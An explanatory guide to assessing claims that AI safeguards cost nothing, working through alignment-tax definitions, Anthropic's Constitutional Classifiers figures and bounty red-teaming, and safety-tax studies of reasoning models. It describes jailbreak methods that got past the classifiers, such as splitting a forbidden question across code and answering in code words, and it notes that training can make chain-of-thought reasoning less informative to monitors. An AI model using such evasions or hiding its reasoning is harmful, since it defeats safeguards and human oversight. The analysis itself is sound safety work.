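# How to assess claims that an AI safety measure costs nothing in performance

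## The claim that safety costs nothing, and the kinds of cost

A safeguard is any measure meant to make an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer, such as a change to a model's training, a filter around the model, a monitoring programme or a rule about when to release it. Safeguards usually cost something, whether in computing, staff time, months of delay or answers that users wanted but did not get. Researchers call this cost the alignment tax, or safety tax. AI developers, researchers and officials nonetheless often say that a particular safeguard has little or no cost, and customers, regulators and journalists have to decide whether to believe them.

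### Recent claims

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 has extra safeguards that pass requests on some topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no such handover, and that in those sessions its performance is "effectively the same" as that of Mythos 5. This claim is about capability and covers only the sessions without a handover.

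Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which accompanied a January 2026 research paper, reports "just ~1% additional compute cost" for the company's new filter against requests for dangerous information, chiefly about weapons. The previous version had raised compute costs by 23.7%. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that also takes little compute, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The conversation is already in the computer's memory at that point, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few words of output.

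Claims about speed tend to be broader. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told an audience on 15 September 2026 that having to choose between speed and safe products is "a false choice", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). Huang also said, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026), that a company whose product is not going to be safe should "take a pause and make sure you get it right". A pause takes time, so his position includes an exception to the claim. The California Governor's Office (2025) made a similar claim on 29 September 2025, when it announced a law on the most capable AI models and said that regulation can protect communities while the AI industry "continues to thrive".

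### Basic terms

Developers first pre-train a language model, a general stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what it refuses. A classifier is a separate, usually smaller automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those it classes as dangerous. The product may then refuse to answer, or it may use a fallback, handing the request to a less capable model, as Fable 5 does. If the request was harmless, the refusal or fallback is a false positive. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests by the model itself or by a filter around it.

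A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for instance, tests advanced knowledge of biology, chemistry and physics. Researchers run the same benchmark on the system with the safeguard and on the system without it, called the baseline, and compare the scores.

The alignment tax is the extra cost of a safer system compared with a less safe alternative, including extra work and weaker performance. With no tax, the safer system performs just as well and costs no more, so nobody has a reason to deploy the less safe one. At the other extreme, making the system safe leaves it useless, and a developer can only choose between an unsafe system and no system. Most real safeguards fall between these extremes.

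Technical papers often narrow the tax to a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the score on a set of general tests before safety training minus the score afterwards:

tax = score before − score after

A model that scores 80 before and 77 after has an alignment tax of 3 points. If it scores 82 after, the tax is −2. A negative tax means that the safeguard improves performance or saves money. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which presents a method for making reasoning models safer "without compromising the general capability", uses a narrower definition that counts only losses on reasoning tasks and treats any gain as zero tax. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* measures the tax from the model as it leaves pre-training, while *SAVeR$^2$* measures it from a reasoning model that has not yet had safety training, so the same safeguard could have a different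 tax under each definition. Neither formula includes money, staff time or delay.

### Leike's three taxes

Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, gave a wider list in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, written soon after the release of ChatGPT. The list consists of performance taxes, development taxes and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is a loss of ability relative to the unaligned baseline. While training the first version of InstructGPT, an early model that follows instructions, OpenAI saw scores fall on some question-answering and translation benchmarks. It recovered most, but not all, of the loss by mixing pre-training text back into the later training. Leike prefers to express such a loss as the extra computing needed to make up for it, because computing has a price.

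Development taxes are the effort and expense of making the model safer, including researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model on which OpenAI based it. Most of this expense does not depend on the model's size, so the same work takes a smaller share of the budget as models grow more expensive. But he added that developers tend to spend more on aligning larger models because more is at stake.

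The time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time between having a pre-trained model and having one aligned well enough to release. The process is slow because many of the steps run one after another and each needs debugging. Staff collect prompts and sample answers, train the model on them, collect comparisons between answers, train a second model to score answers, use those scores in further training, and then evaluate the result with human judges. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, the team could produce a fairly good model in about three months because it could reuse code and data. He warned against assuming that this saving will continue, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

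Leike measures delay from the end of pre-training, so a safeguard that slows the research itself would not count. The difference between slowing research and delaying release matters in the 2026 debate about slowing AI down. An opinion piece in Observer argues for stricter testing before a model reaches the market, similar to drug trials, while investment and research continue at full pace. Someone who says that such a rule does not slow AI may mean only that it does not slow work in the laboratories.

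### Costs outside the list

Leike mentions the refusal of harmless requests only in passing, as a possible addition to the performance tax. These refusals need to be counted separately, because standard benchmarks do not capture usability well and a model's scores can hold steady while some users lose most of its value to them. At launch, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on most requests about biology and chemistry. A biologist could lose much of the newer model's benefit while a novelist noticed no change, and an average over all sessions hides that difference. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) makes the complaint on behalf of security teams, whose legitimate work during an attack can resemble the attack itself. He wrote for Talos, the threat research group of Cisco, which sells security products.

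A safeguard can also weaken another protection. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and observers read it for signs of trouble. Monitorability is how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning and actions. Training a model to keep objectionable material out of its reasoning may make the text cleaner but less informative. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to shield it from this kind of pressure. This protected monitorability, but users could no longer read the reasoning.

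Privacy can be traded in the same way. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all business traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the company opened a trial of an alternative in November 2026. Customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and automated systems search the conversations for suspicious patterns. Customers regain control of their data but pay for the storage, and that expense would not appear in Anthropic's own account of what the safeguard costs.

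### Gross and net cost

The costs described so far are gross costs, meaning what the safeguard takes away. The net cost is the gross cost minus the harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a filter costs a company $1 million a year in computing and lost business, and lowers the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 3% to 1%. The gross cost is $1 million and the expected harm falls by $2 million, so the net cost is minus $1 million. The filter is well worth its price, but customers whose requests it blocks would be right to object if the company called it free, because it still has a gross cost.

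The answer also depends on whose harm is counted. If the accident would hurt outsiders who cannot recover their losses, the measure costs the company $1 million and brings it no benefit, although society comes out ahead. *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Homeland Security News Wire's account of the slowdown debate, describes how pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the 737 Max's limitations, and people died as a result.

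Developers sometimes argue from net cost themselves. OpenAI announced a pause in part of its work in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by saying its own guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might make such a pause necessary. If so, the guardrails save time overall. But an assessor cannot observe a pause that did not happen, and the estimate comes from a company with a product to sell. Assessors should first test a claim that a safeguard costs nothing against its gross costs, which are easier to check.

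### Why the claim is attractive

Leike explains that if several companies have equally capable pre-trained models and one adds a safeguard that makes its model worse at some task, customers who care about that task can move to a competitor. Switching is easy for businesses that use the models through a programming interface. Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market. His example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which had more conservative restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and gained fewer users. He noted that the products also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show that the restrictions caused the difference in users.

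The same logic applies to speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) is named for a situation in which each party does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that everyone slow down. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has distinguished between companies and governments finding the will to accept an alignment tax and researchers reducing it. Reducing it to zero would make that will unnecessary, because companies would lose no sales by adopting the safeguard and no law would be needed to enforce it.

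This gives researchers a legitimate reason to look for methods with little overhead. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that developers are more likely to adopt a safety technique when it is simple to add and takes little away from general ability. Its own method inserts synthetic text into the existing training data, and it reports "a marginal effect on general capabilities". Anthropic's experience supports the argument. Its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's protections, from 86% to 4.4%, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that computing costs and refusals limited the system's prospects for deployment.

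Keeping the cost of safety low matters less when a system doesn't have to compete in a market. Leike's example is AI systems that do alignment research. If the computing for that research would normally cost 1% as much as developing a new model, an alignment tax of 1,000% raises it only to 11%. A developer might reasonably accept that, provided the tax does not compound from one generation of models to the next.

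Developers also have a commercial reason to make this claim, which bears more on their announcements than on their research. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years. She also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public and need to keep customers from moving to cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer in that position has a strong incentive to tell buyers that safety has not made the product worse. Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, goes further and treats safety as a selling point. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, quotes him as saying that any laboratory that neglects alignment "will fall behind". Zuckerberg used the argument to oppose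 a coordinated slowdown, and Huang, whose company sells the chips on which the industry runs, used it to oppose new laws.

Companies' admissions that safety has a cost deserve somewhat more weight than their claims that it has none, because the admissions do less for sales. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded in February 2026 that his company struggles to balance safety with profits. Conduct is also evidence, since a company that resists a safety rule probably expects it to cost something, although it may also think the rule badly drafted. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the New York legislator Alex Bores pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. OpenAI replies that it is working on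 safeguards that governments have yet to require.

Even without a commercial motive, the wording of a result can make a small loss disappear. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) presents a "performance-preserving" method, and its table of results labels every change smaller than 2% as "No Loss". Two per cent may be trivial for one user and serious for another. For this reason an assessor should settle on a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss that would still count as no meaningful loss, before looking at the results. The questions then come in this order:

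1. Which safeguard does the claim concern, what is the baseline, and which kind of cost is supposedly zero?
2. What does the safeguard do to the model's capability on the tasks its users care about?
3. Could the test have detected a loss as large as the non-inferiority margin?
4. Which harmless requests does the safeguard refuse or divert, and who makes them?
5. How much computing and waiting time does it add, and does it weaken any other protection?
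6. How long does it delay research and release?
7. Does it change behaviour at all, including under red-teaming, in which people or programs try to defeat it?

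## Writing the claim in a form that can be tested

Most claims that a safeguard is free, or nearly free, leave out details that a test would need. United Nations University's *From ‘Catching Bad Words’ to ‘Understanding Bad Intent’*, for example, introduces Anthropic's second generation of filters against jailbreaks as "incredibly fast and efficient". That may be true, but no measurement could contradict it until somebody says how fast, and compared with what. An assessor therefore begins by rewriting the claim so that a measurement could prove it wrong. The rewritten claim has to state six things:

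1. Which version of the safeguard it concerns, with which settings.
2. What the comparison is. For a claim of zero cost it should be the baseline, but developers often compare a new safeguard with an older one.
3. Which cost is zero or small: capability, refusals, computing, waiting time, development or delay.
4. The unit in which the claim counts that cost, such as a request, a session, a user or a finished task.
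5. Which users and tasks the figure covers.
6. How large a loss still counts as none, which is the non-inferiority margin.

The claim in testable form is that version V of the safeguard adds less than margin M of cost C per unit U, compared with baseline B, for users and tasks T. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good example to practice on because the company has published figures for two generations of them, and the best-known figures differ on almost every one of these items.

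### The first generation

The name comes from the "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language for which content is allowed. The rules allow recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Anthropic uses a language model without refusal training to write thousands of allowed and forbidden requests and answers. It then varies them by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains two classifiers on the result. The input classifier checks the user's request. The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, estimating at each token (a word or part of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the answer stops there.

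*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this system. The first was a prototype covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who found a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none of them got adequate answers to all ten target questions. The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for a commercial product.

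The second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics, and its false positive rate on the same traffic was about 1.74%. The third used the same methods but covered only chemical weapons. The figures quoted earlier come from this third version, which cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% and increased computing by 23.7%. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

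Constitutional Classifiers reports results from different versions of its system. The version that withstood 3,000 hours of attack refused 44% of traffic, while another raised refusals by only 0.38 points. A sentence that reported the 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points together would be true, but readers would naturally assume that one system achieved both. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration on chemical weapons to the public, and 339 people attacked it for roughly 3,700 hours in total. Four of them got through all eight questions, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak.

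The 86% was measured on attacks with a good chance of working, because Anthropic generated 10,000 attack prompts and discarded those that failed even against a model without refusal training. Prompts sampled from the human red-teamers succeeded against ordinary Claude only about 14% of the time, and 0.5% of the time with both classifiers in place. The classifiers helped a great deal on both sets, but the size of the benefit depends on which attacks the tester collects.

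Nor did Anthropic meter the 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from the length of 1,000 real exchanges and the company's list prices:

added computing = price of the classifiers' reading ÷ price of the model's reading and writing

The average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output. The classifiers process all of it but generate almost no text, and they run on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they guard. The percentage they add therefore depends on the guarded model as well as on the classifiers. The same classifiers doing the same work would add a smaller percentage if they guarded a more expensive model.

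### The second generation

Further testing revealed two weaknesses in the separate input and output classifiers. Attackers could scatter a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of computer code and have the model reassemble it. They could also have the model answer in code words, such as "food flavorings" for chemical reagents, so that the answer looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the request. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. It was harder to fool but cost about 50% more to run than the earlier pair.

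Anthropic then looked for ways to run the expensive classifier less often. In a two-stage design, a cheap first stage checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a stronger second stage. If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the first stage escalates a fraction f of traffic, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

*Constitutional Classifiers++* gives enough numbers to check this. In the first two-stage system, the first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second-stage one and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per input, the system averages 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or 77%, because it processed all the traffic. The paper reports the same share.

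The final system replaces the stage that uses less compute with a linear probe. While a model processes text, it computes many numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Training averages the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. Since the model has to compute the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. In the paper's example, which uses Google's open Gemma 3 models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier would need about 8 billion.

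With c₁ close to zero and 5.5% of traffic escalated, average compute falls to about 0.055. That is roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold reduction the paper reports at this step. Out of every 100,000 exchanges, about 5,500 go to the second stage, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system combines this classifier's score, weighted at 45%, with the probe's, weighted at 55%, and refuses about 50 of the 5,500. The first stage can be oversensitive because its false alarms only send exchanges to the second stage for another check.

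This design has a weakness, because an attack that the first stage misses never reaches the second. In an invented example, if the probe caught 98% of attacks and the second stage caught 95% of those passed to it, together they would catch about 93%. A saving in computation therefore means little until somebody has attacked the more efficient system. In a 2025 study that led to this work, Anthropic reported cutting the computation used by classifiers more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance, but warned that it had not studied attacks aimed directly at the new classifiers.

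Anthropic commissioned about 1,700 hours of red-teaming on the final system. In about 198,000 attempts, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They had found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier design. The lower rate is encouraging, but it is based on only one discovery. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 discoveries on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. It is also encouraging that Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 and given the attackers sample questions with marking schemes, which should have made discoveries easier.

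### Forty times cheaper than what?

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. The third column of the table below is calculated from the second, assuming the earlier design adds the 23.7% reported in 2025.

| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Implied addition to the model's own computing | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
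| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 6.6% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.8% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The paper's headline saving of "40x" comes from dividing 150 by 3.5. This compares the new filter with the exchange classifier, a design that Anthropic had introduced in the same paper and that used more compute than its predecessor. The abstract includes the qualifier "compared to our baseline exchange classifier", but a summary could easily omit it. A customer who wants to compare the new filter's compute use with the previous generation's should divide 100 by 3.5, which gives a saving of about 29x.

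The same paper also includes a 100-fold saving compared with running the small Haiku classifier on every exchange. That figure comes from a trial on a collection of saved attacks. In live traffic, the system sends 5.5% of exchanges to that classifier, so the equivalent saving is about 18-fold (1 ÷ 0.055). All of these multiples can be correct.

None of them gives the customer's total saving. If answering a request takes 100 units of computing without a filter, it takes 123.7 with the earlier filter and about 100.8 with the new one. The new filter uses 1/29 as much computing as the earlier one, which reduces the computing for the whole service by about 19%. The service still uses 0.8% more computing than it would with no filter.

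That 0.8% fits the "~1%" in Anthropic's announcement, though the two figures are less comparable than they look. The earlier design in the 2026 comparison is a re-creation. It has a smaller output classifier than the 2025 system, guards a different model and covers more kinds of weapon, so its true overhead may differ from 23.7%. The announced figure is also for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, and the percentage would probably be larger on a Sonnet model, which is smaller and less expensive. The calculation shows that the published figures are compatible with one another but can't confirm any of them.

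### Two refusal rates for the earlier system

The 2025 and 2026 papers count different things in their refusal figures, so their figures for the earlier system, 0.38% and 0.073% respectively, don't contradict each other.

The 0.38 figure is the increase, in percentage points, in how often Claude refused when the classifiers were added, which Anthropic measured on 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai. The increase comes to about 19 conversations, and a later section considers whether a sample of 5,000 is large enough to establish a real difference. The 0.073% figure is the share of all production queries that the re-created system refused in its first week of use. The first figure is per conversation and the second is per query, and a conversation may contain many queries.

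Anthropic also set the two systems' thresholds differently. For the 2025 system, it allowed up to 0.5 points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and up to 5% on single questions. For the re-created system, it aimed for 0.1% on WildChat. The stricter limit probably explains part of the gap.

The size of the improvement depends on which of the two figures is the baseline. Anthropic announced that the new system's 0.05% refusal rate was "an 87% drop from the original classifiers system", which uses the 0.38% figure. Measured from 0.073%, the drop is 32%. The final system also refuses more than the two-stage system just before it, 50 queries in 100,000 compared with 36, and a claim that mentions only computing would omit this. The change that cut computing eightfold may have caused some of this increase, although the systems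 ran at different times and the traffic may have changed too.

The announcement also describes the 0.05% as a rate "on harmless queries", whereas the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries were presumably real attempts to get dangerous information, so false positives make up less than 0.05% of traffic, and the announcement's wording makes the safeguard look slightly worse than it is. Most of the evidence comes from a shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. In a shadow deployment, a system runs on real traffic and records what it would have blocked without blocking it. This works well for counting refusals, but it can't show how users respond to them, for instance by rephrasing the question or giving up.

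### Units, users and margins

A refusal rate of 0.05% per query is negligible for a person who asks one question. But suppose a company uses Claude for automated tasks that take 200 exchanges each, and one refusal ruins a task. If refusals fell at random, about 10% of tasks would fail (1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰). In practice, refusals cluster around certain subjects, so most companies would lose almost no tasks and a few would lose many. The same safeguard can affect one query in 2,000 and a tenth of some customer's tasks, so an assessor needs the claim stated in the unit that matches the customer's work.

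The first system increased refusals by an average of 0.38 percentage points, but the increase was larger for chemistry questions. When Sharma and colleagues tested the classifiers on 1,000 chemistry questions from WildChat, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. The false positive rate was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, the graduate-level collection from which GPQA Diamond is drawn. An expert chemist could have had about one question in four refused, while other users rarely met a refusal. Exam questions are an imperfect stand-in for a chemist's daily work, and the researchers found that larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. For the second generation, the announced 0.05% is an average over all users, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* mentions that the probe flagged harmless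 scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

The kind of cost also matters. The "~1%" covers the computing needed to run the filter, but not the work of writing the rules, generating the training data and paying people to attack the result, which are development taxes in Leike's sense. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the first bounty programme and $55,000 after the public demonstration. These sums are small for a company of its size and don't grow with each request, but they would matter more to a smaller developer copying the method.

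Anthropic described the cost of its first classifier system differently once it had a cheaper one. In February 2025 it wrote that the system dramatically improved robustness "with only minimal additional cost". Eleven months later its researchers treated the same cost as an obstacle to deployment. Both descriptions are defensible, because a cost can be small for a research prototype and large for a product with millions of users. But a buyer who had set a margin of, say, 5% for added computing would have known in 2025 that the first system failed and in 2026 that the second passed.

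### The claim in full

With the blanks filled in, the claim about the second generation reads roughly as follows:

> The January 2026 version of Constitutional Classifiers++, which guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, adds about 1% to the computing needed for an average exchange on Claude Opus 4.0, compared with the same model without classifiers. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raises the refusal rate by at most 0.05 percentage points, averaged over all traffic in December 2025. An increase of up to 2% in computing, or of up to 0.1 percentage points in the refusal rate, counts as negligible. The claim does not cover development costs, or refusals among people who work in chemistry and biology.

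The 2% and 0.1-point margins are examples, and each buyer would have to choose their own. The rest of the claim comes from Anthropic. In this form, the claim is modest and credible, and much narrower than "safety costs nothing".

The computing figure and the refusal rate come entirely from Anthropic's own measurements. Only the company can see its production traffic, its escalation rate and how much computing its internal models use. The International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted *Constitutional Classifiers++* in 2026, but reviewers judge a paper's methods and reasoning and do not normally audit a company's logs.

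The evidence on robustness is somewhat more independent, because outsiders carried out the attacks. The UK and US governments' AI testing institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI also red-teamed various versions. Anthropic still chose the questions, set the rewards and designed the automated grading that decided which attacks had succeeded. It also disclosed that experts outside the bounty programme had used automated tools and considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system that preceded the final one.

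Outsiders can confirm that a probe takes little compute by running one on an open model, and they can check whether the published ratios are consistent with one another. A buyer that employs chemists can also send a few hundred of the chemists' ordinary questions to the product and count the refusals, which would fill the largest gap in the claim.

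## Measuring what safety training does to capability

In the narrow sense, the alignment tax is the drop in test scores from a baseline model to the safety-trained model, so its size depends heavily on which model serves as the baseline.

In an invented example, a finished model scores 72 on a set of general tests. The raw pre-trained model scored 60, partly because it tended to continue a question instead of answering it. A version trained only to be helpful, with no safety examples, scored 75, and last year's product scored 68. The finished model therefore shows a gain of 12 points over the raw model, a loss of 3 points from the helpful-only version, and a gain of 4 points over last year's product.

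Only the 3 points isolate the effect of the safety training. The raw model also lacks everything else that post-training teaches, and last year's product may have been trained with less data and computing. A developer who announces that a new model is safer and more capable than its predecessor has not measured how much safety training reduced its capability. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), which compares how much safety training reduces performance in different languages, uses an unaligned version of the same model as its baseline for this reason. A model may answer badly in some language because safety training harmed it or because it never learned the language well, and this baseline makes it possible to distinguish the two.

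The assessor also has to check that the training made the model safer. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) treats the tax as the capability a model loses in reaching a fixed safety target, so a method that never reaches the target can't be credited with a low tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on examples of refusals, using a memory-saving method that leaves most of the model frozen. The model's average reasoning score barely changed, from 57.8% to 58.0%, but its average safety score also stayed at 38.3%.

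### Early measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) avoided the baseline problem by using a prompt instead of training. The researchers ran the same tests with and without a text before each question that presented the AI as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On two tests of Python programming, smaller models did significantly worse with the prompt, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better. But on Lambada, which asks a model to predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered performance by an amount unrelated to model size, according to Canale's review of the literature.

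OpenAI's InstructGPT made the alignment tax widely known. It was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Leike timed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that human judges preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the raw 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred InstructGPT about 85% of the time when it was the same size as GPT-3. The same training can therefore cause the benchmark losses Leike described and make a model much more useful.

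The alignment training used little computing power. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, pre-training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit equal to one day of work at a million billion calculations per second. For the largest InstructGPT model, training on human-written answers took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the pre-training. Leike's guess of 5% to 20% was higher, presumably because it also covered staff and raters. OpenAI's researchers concluded that spending on alignment was, at the time, more cost-effective than training larger models, at least for their customers' tasks.

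This result is encouraging, but its baseline is the raw model. The judges rewarded answers for following instructions as well as for avoiding harm, and most of the gain may have come from following instructions. The comparison doesn't show how the harmlessness part of the training would have compared with helpfulness training alone.

### The safety tax in reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write a chain of thought before answering, showed much larger losses. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started from three open models with 32 billion parameters: s1.1, LIMO and a version of DeepSeek-R1. All three came from the same instruction-following model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, but learned to reason through different training. That training had also made them more likely to answer harmful questions.

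Huang and colleagues then gave each model 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, a harmful question leads to a fixed thought, "I should not answer this question!", and a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length about the request before it declines. The tests of reasoning were AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), GPQA and MATH500, another set of mathematics problems. To test safety, the researchers asked 1,000 harmful questions and had an automated judge count the harmful answers. For s1.1 the results were:

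| Stage | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1, after reasoning training | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 with DirectRefusal | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 with SafeChain | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the reasoning score by 30.9 points, more than the 22.6 that reasoning training had added. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points and left the model answering almost a third of the harmful questions. The table also shows that the choice of baseline can reverse the sign of the tax. Compared with Qwen-32B-Instruct, the SafeChain model has a tax of −15.5 points, so a developer could truthfully announce that it reasons far better than the model it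 came from.

DirectRefusal lowered the GPQA scores of the other two models by about 15 points each. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by only 1 point, but it reduced that model's harmful answers only from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO had the worst tradeoff. SafeChain lowered its score by 8 points with no measurable safety benefit, as its harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so s1.1's ten-point drop after SafeChain training amounts to three questions, a problem covered in the next section. Xie and colleagues later trained the same model on DirectRefusal with nearly the same settings. They found almost the same loss on GPQA as Huang and colleagues, but a fall of 18 points on MATH500 instead of 43. The two teams share a researcher, so the difference probably comes from scoring or chance rather than from different understandings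 of the method.

The training was also crude by commercial standards. With DirectRefusal, it took ten minutes on eight processors and consisted only of refusals. It used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, whereas DeepSeek had finished R1 with a round of reinforcement learning meant to improve both safety and reasoning. Huang and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to reinforcement learning. They showed that crude training can make a model safe while ruining much of its reasoning, which is a good reason to ask for the measurement.

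*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as a loss of capability that safety training "will inevitably" cause. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), another survey, treats the evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, without assuming that a loss must occur. The second view fits the experiments better, because the size of the loss depends heavily on how the training is done.

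### Why capability falls

One explanation for a loss of capability is that new learning interferes with old. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, raising some and lowering others. If the parameters that help a model refuse also help it do algebra, a step that makes it more likely to refuse can make its algebra worse.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that ordinary safety training spreads its changes widely. In most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, the change was spread over the equivalent of 40 to 100 independent directions, although earlier research suggests that refusal depends on only a few. They therefore tried low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each table of weights W and trains a small addition to it:

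new weights = W + B × A

In the smallest version, B is a single column of numbers and A is a single row. For a 5,000 by 5,000 table of weights, training then adjusts 10,000 numbers instead of 25 million, and the change can point in only one direction.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman applied this to reasoning models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, using the same DirectRefusal data that had done so much damage before. The models became about as safe as with full training and kept reasoning scores close to the originals. The 14-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower in programming and the 8-billion-parameter model slightly lower in competition mathematics, while the 7-billion-parameter model improved on every test. The researchers did not test jailbreaks.

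Their method doesn't work for every kind of model. They argue that it succeeds because reasoning draws on many directions and can tolerate a small disturbance, and they found that it stopped helping with an ordinary instruction-following model. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 64.3% on a test of following instructions, 51.9% after two rounds of safety training, and 29.4% when those rounds used LoRA. A buyer who hears that a developer used a training method "without a safety tax" should ask which kind of model the evidence came from.

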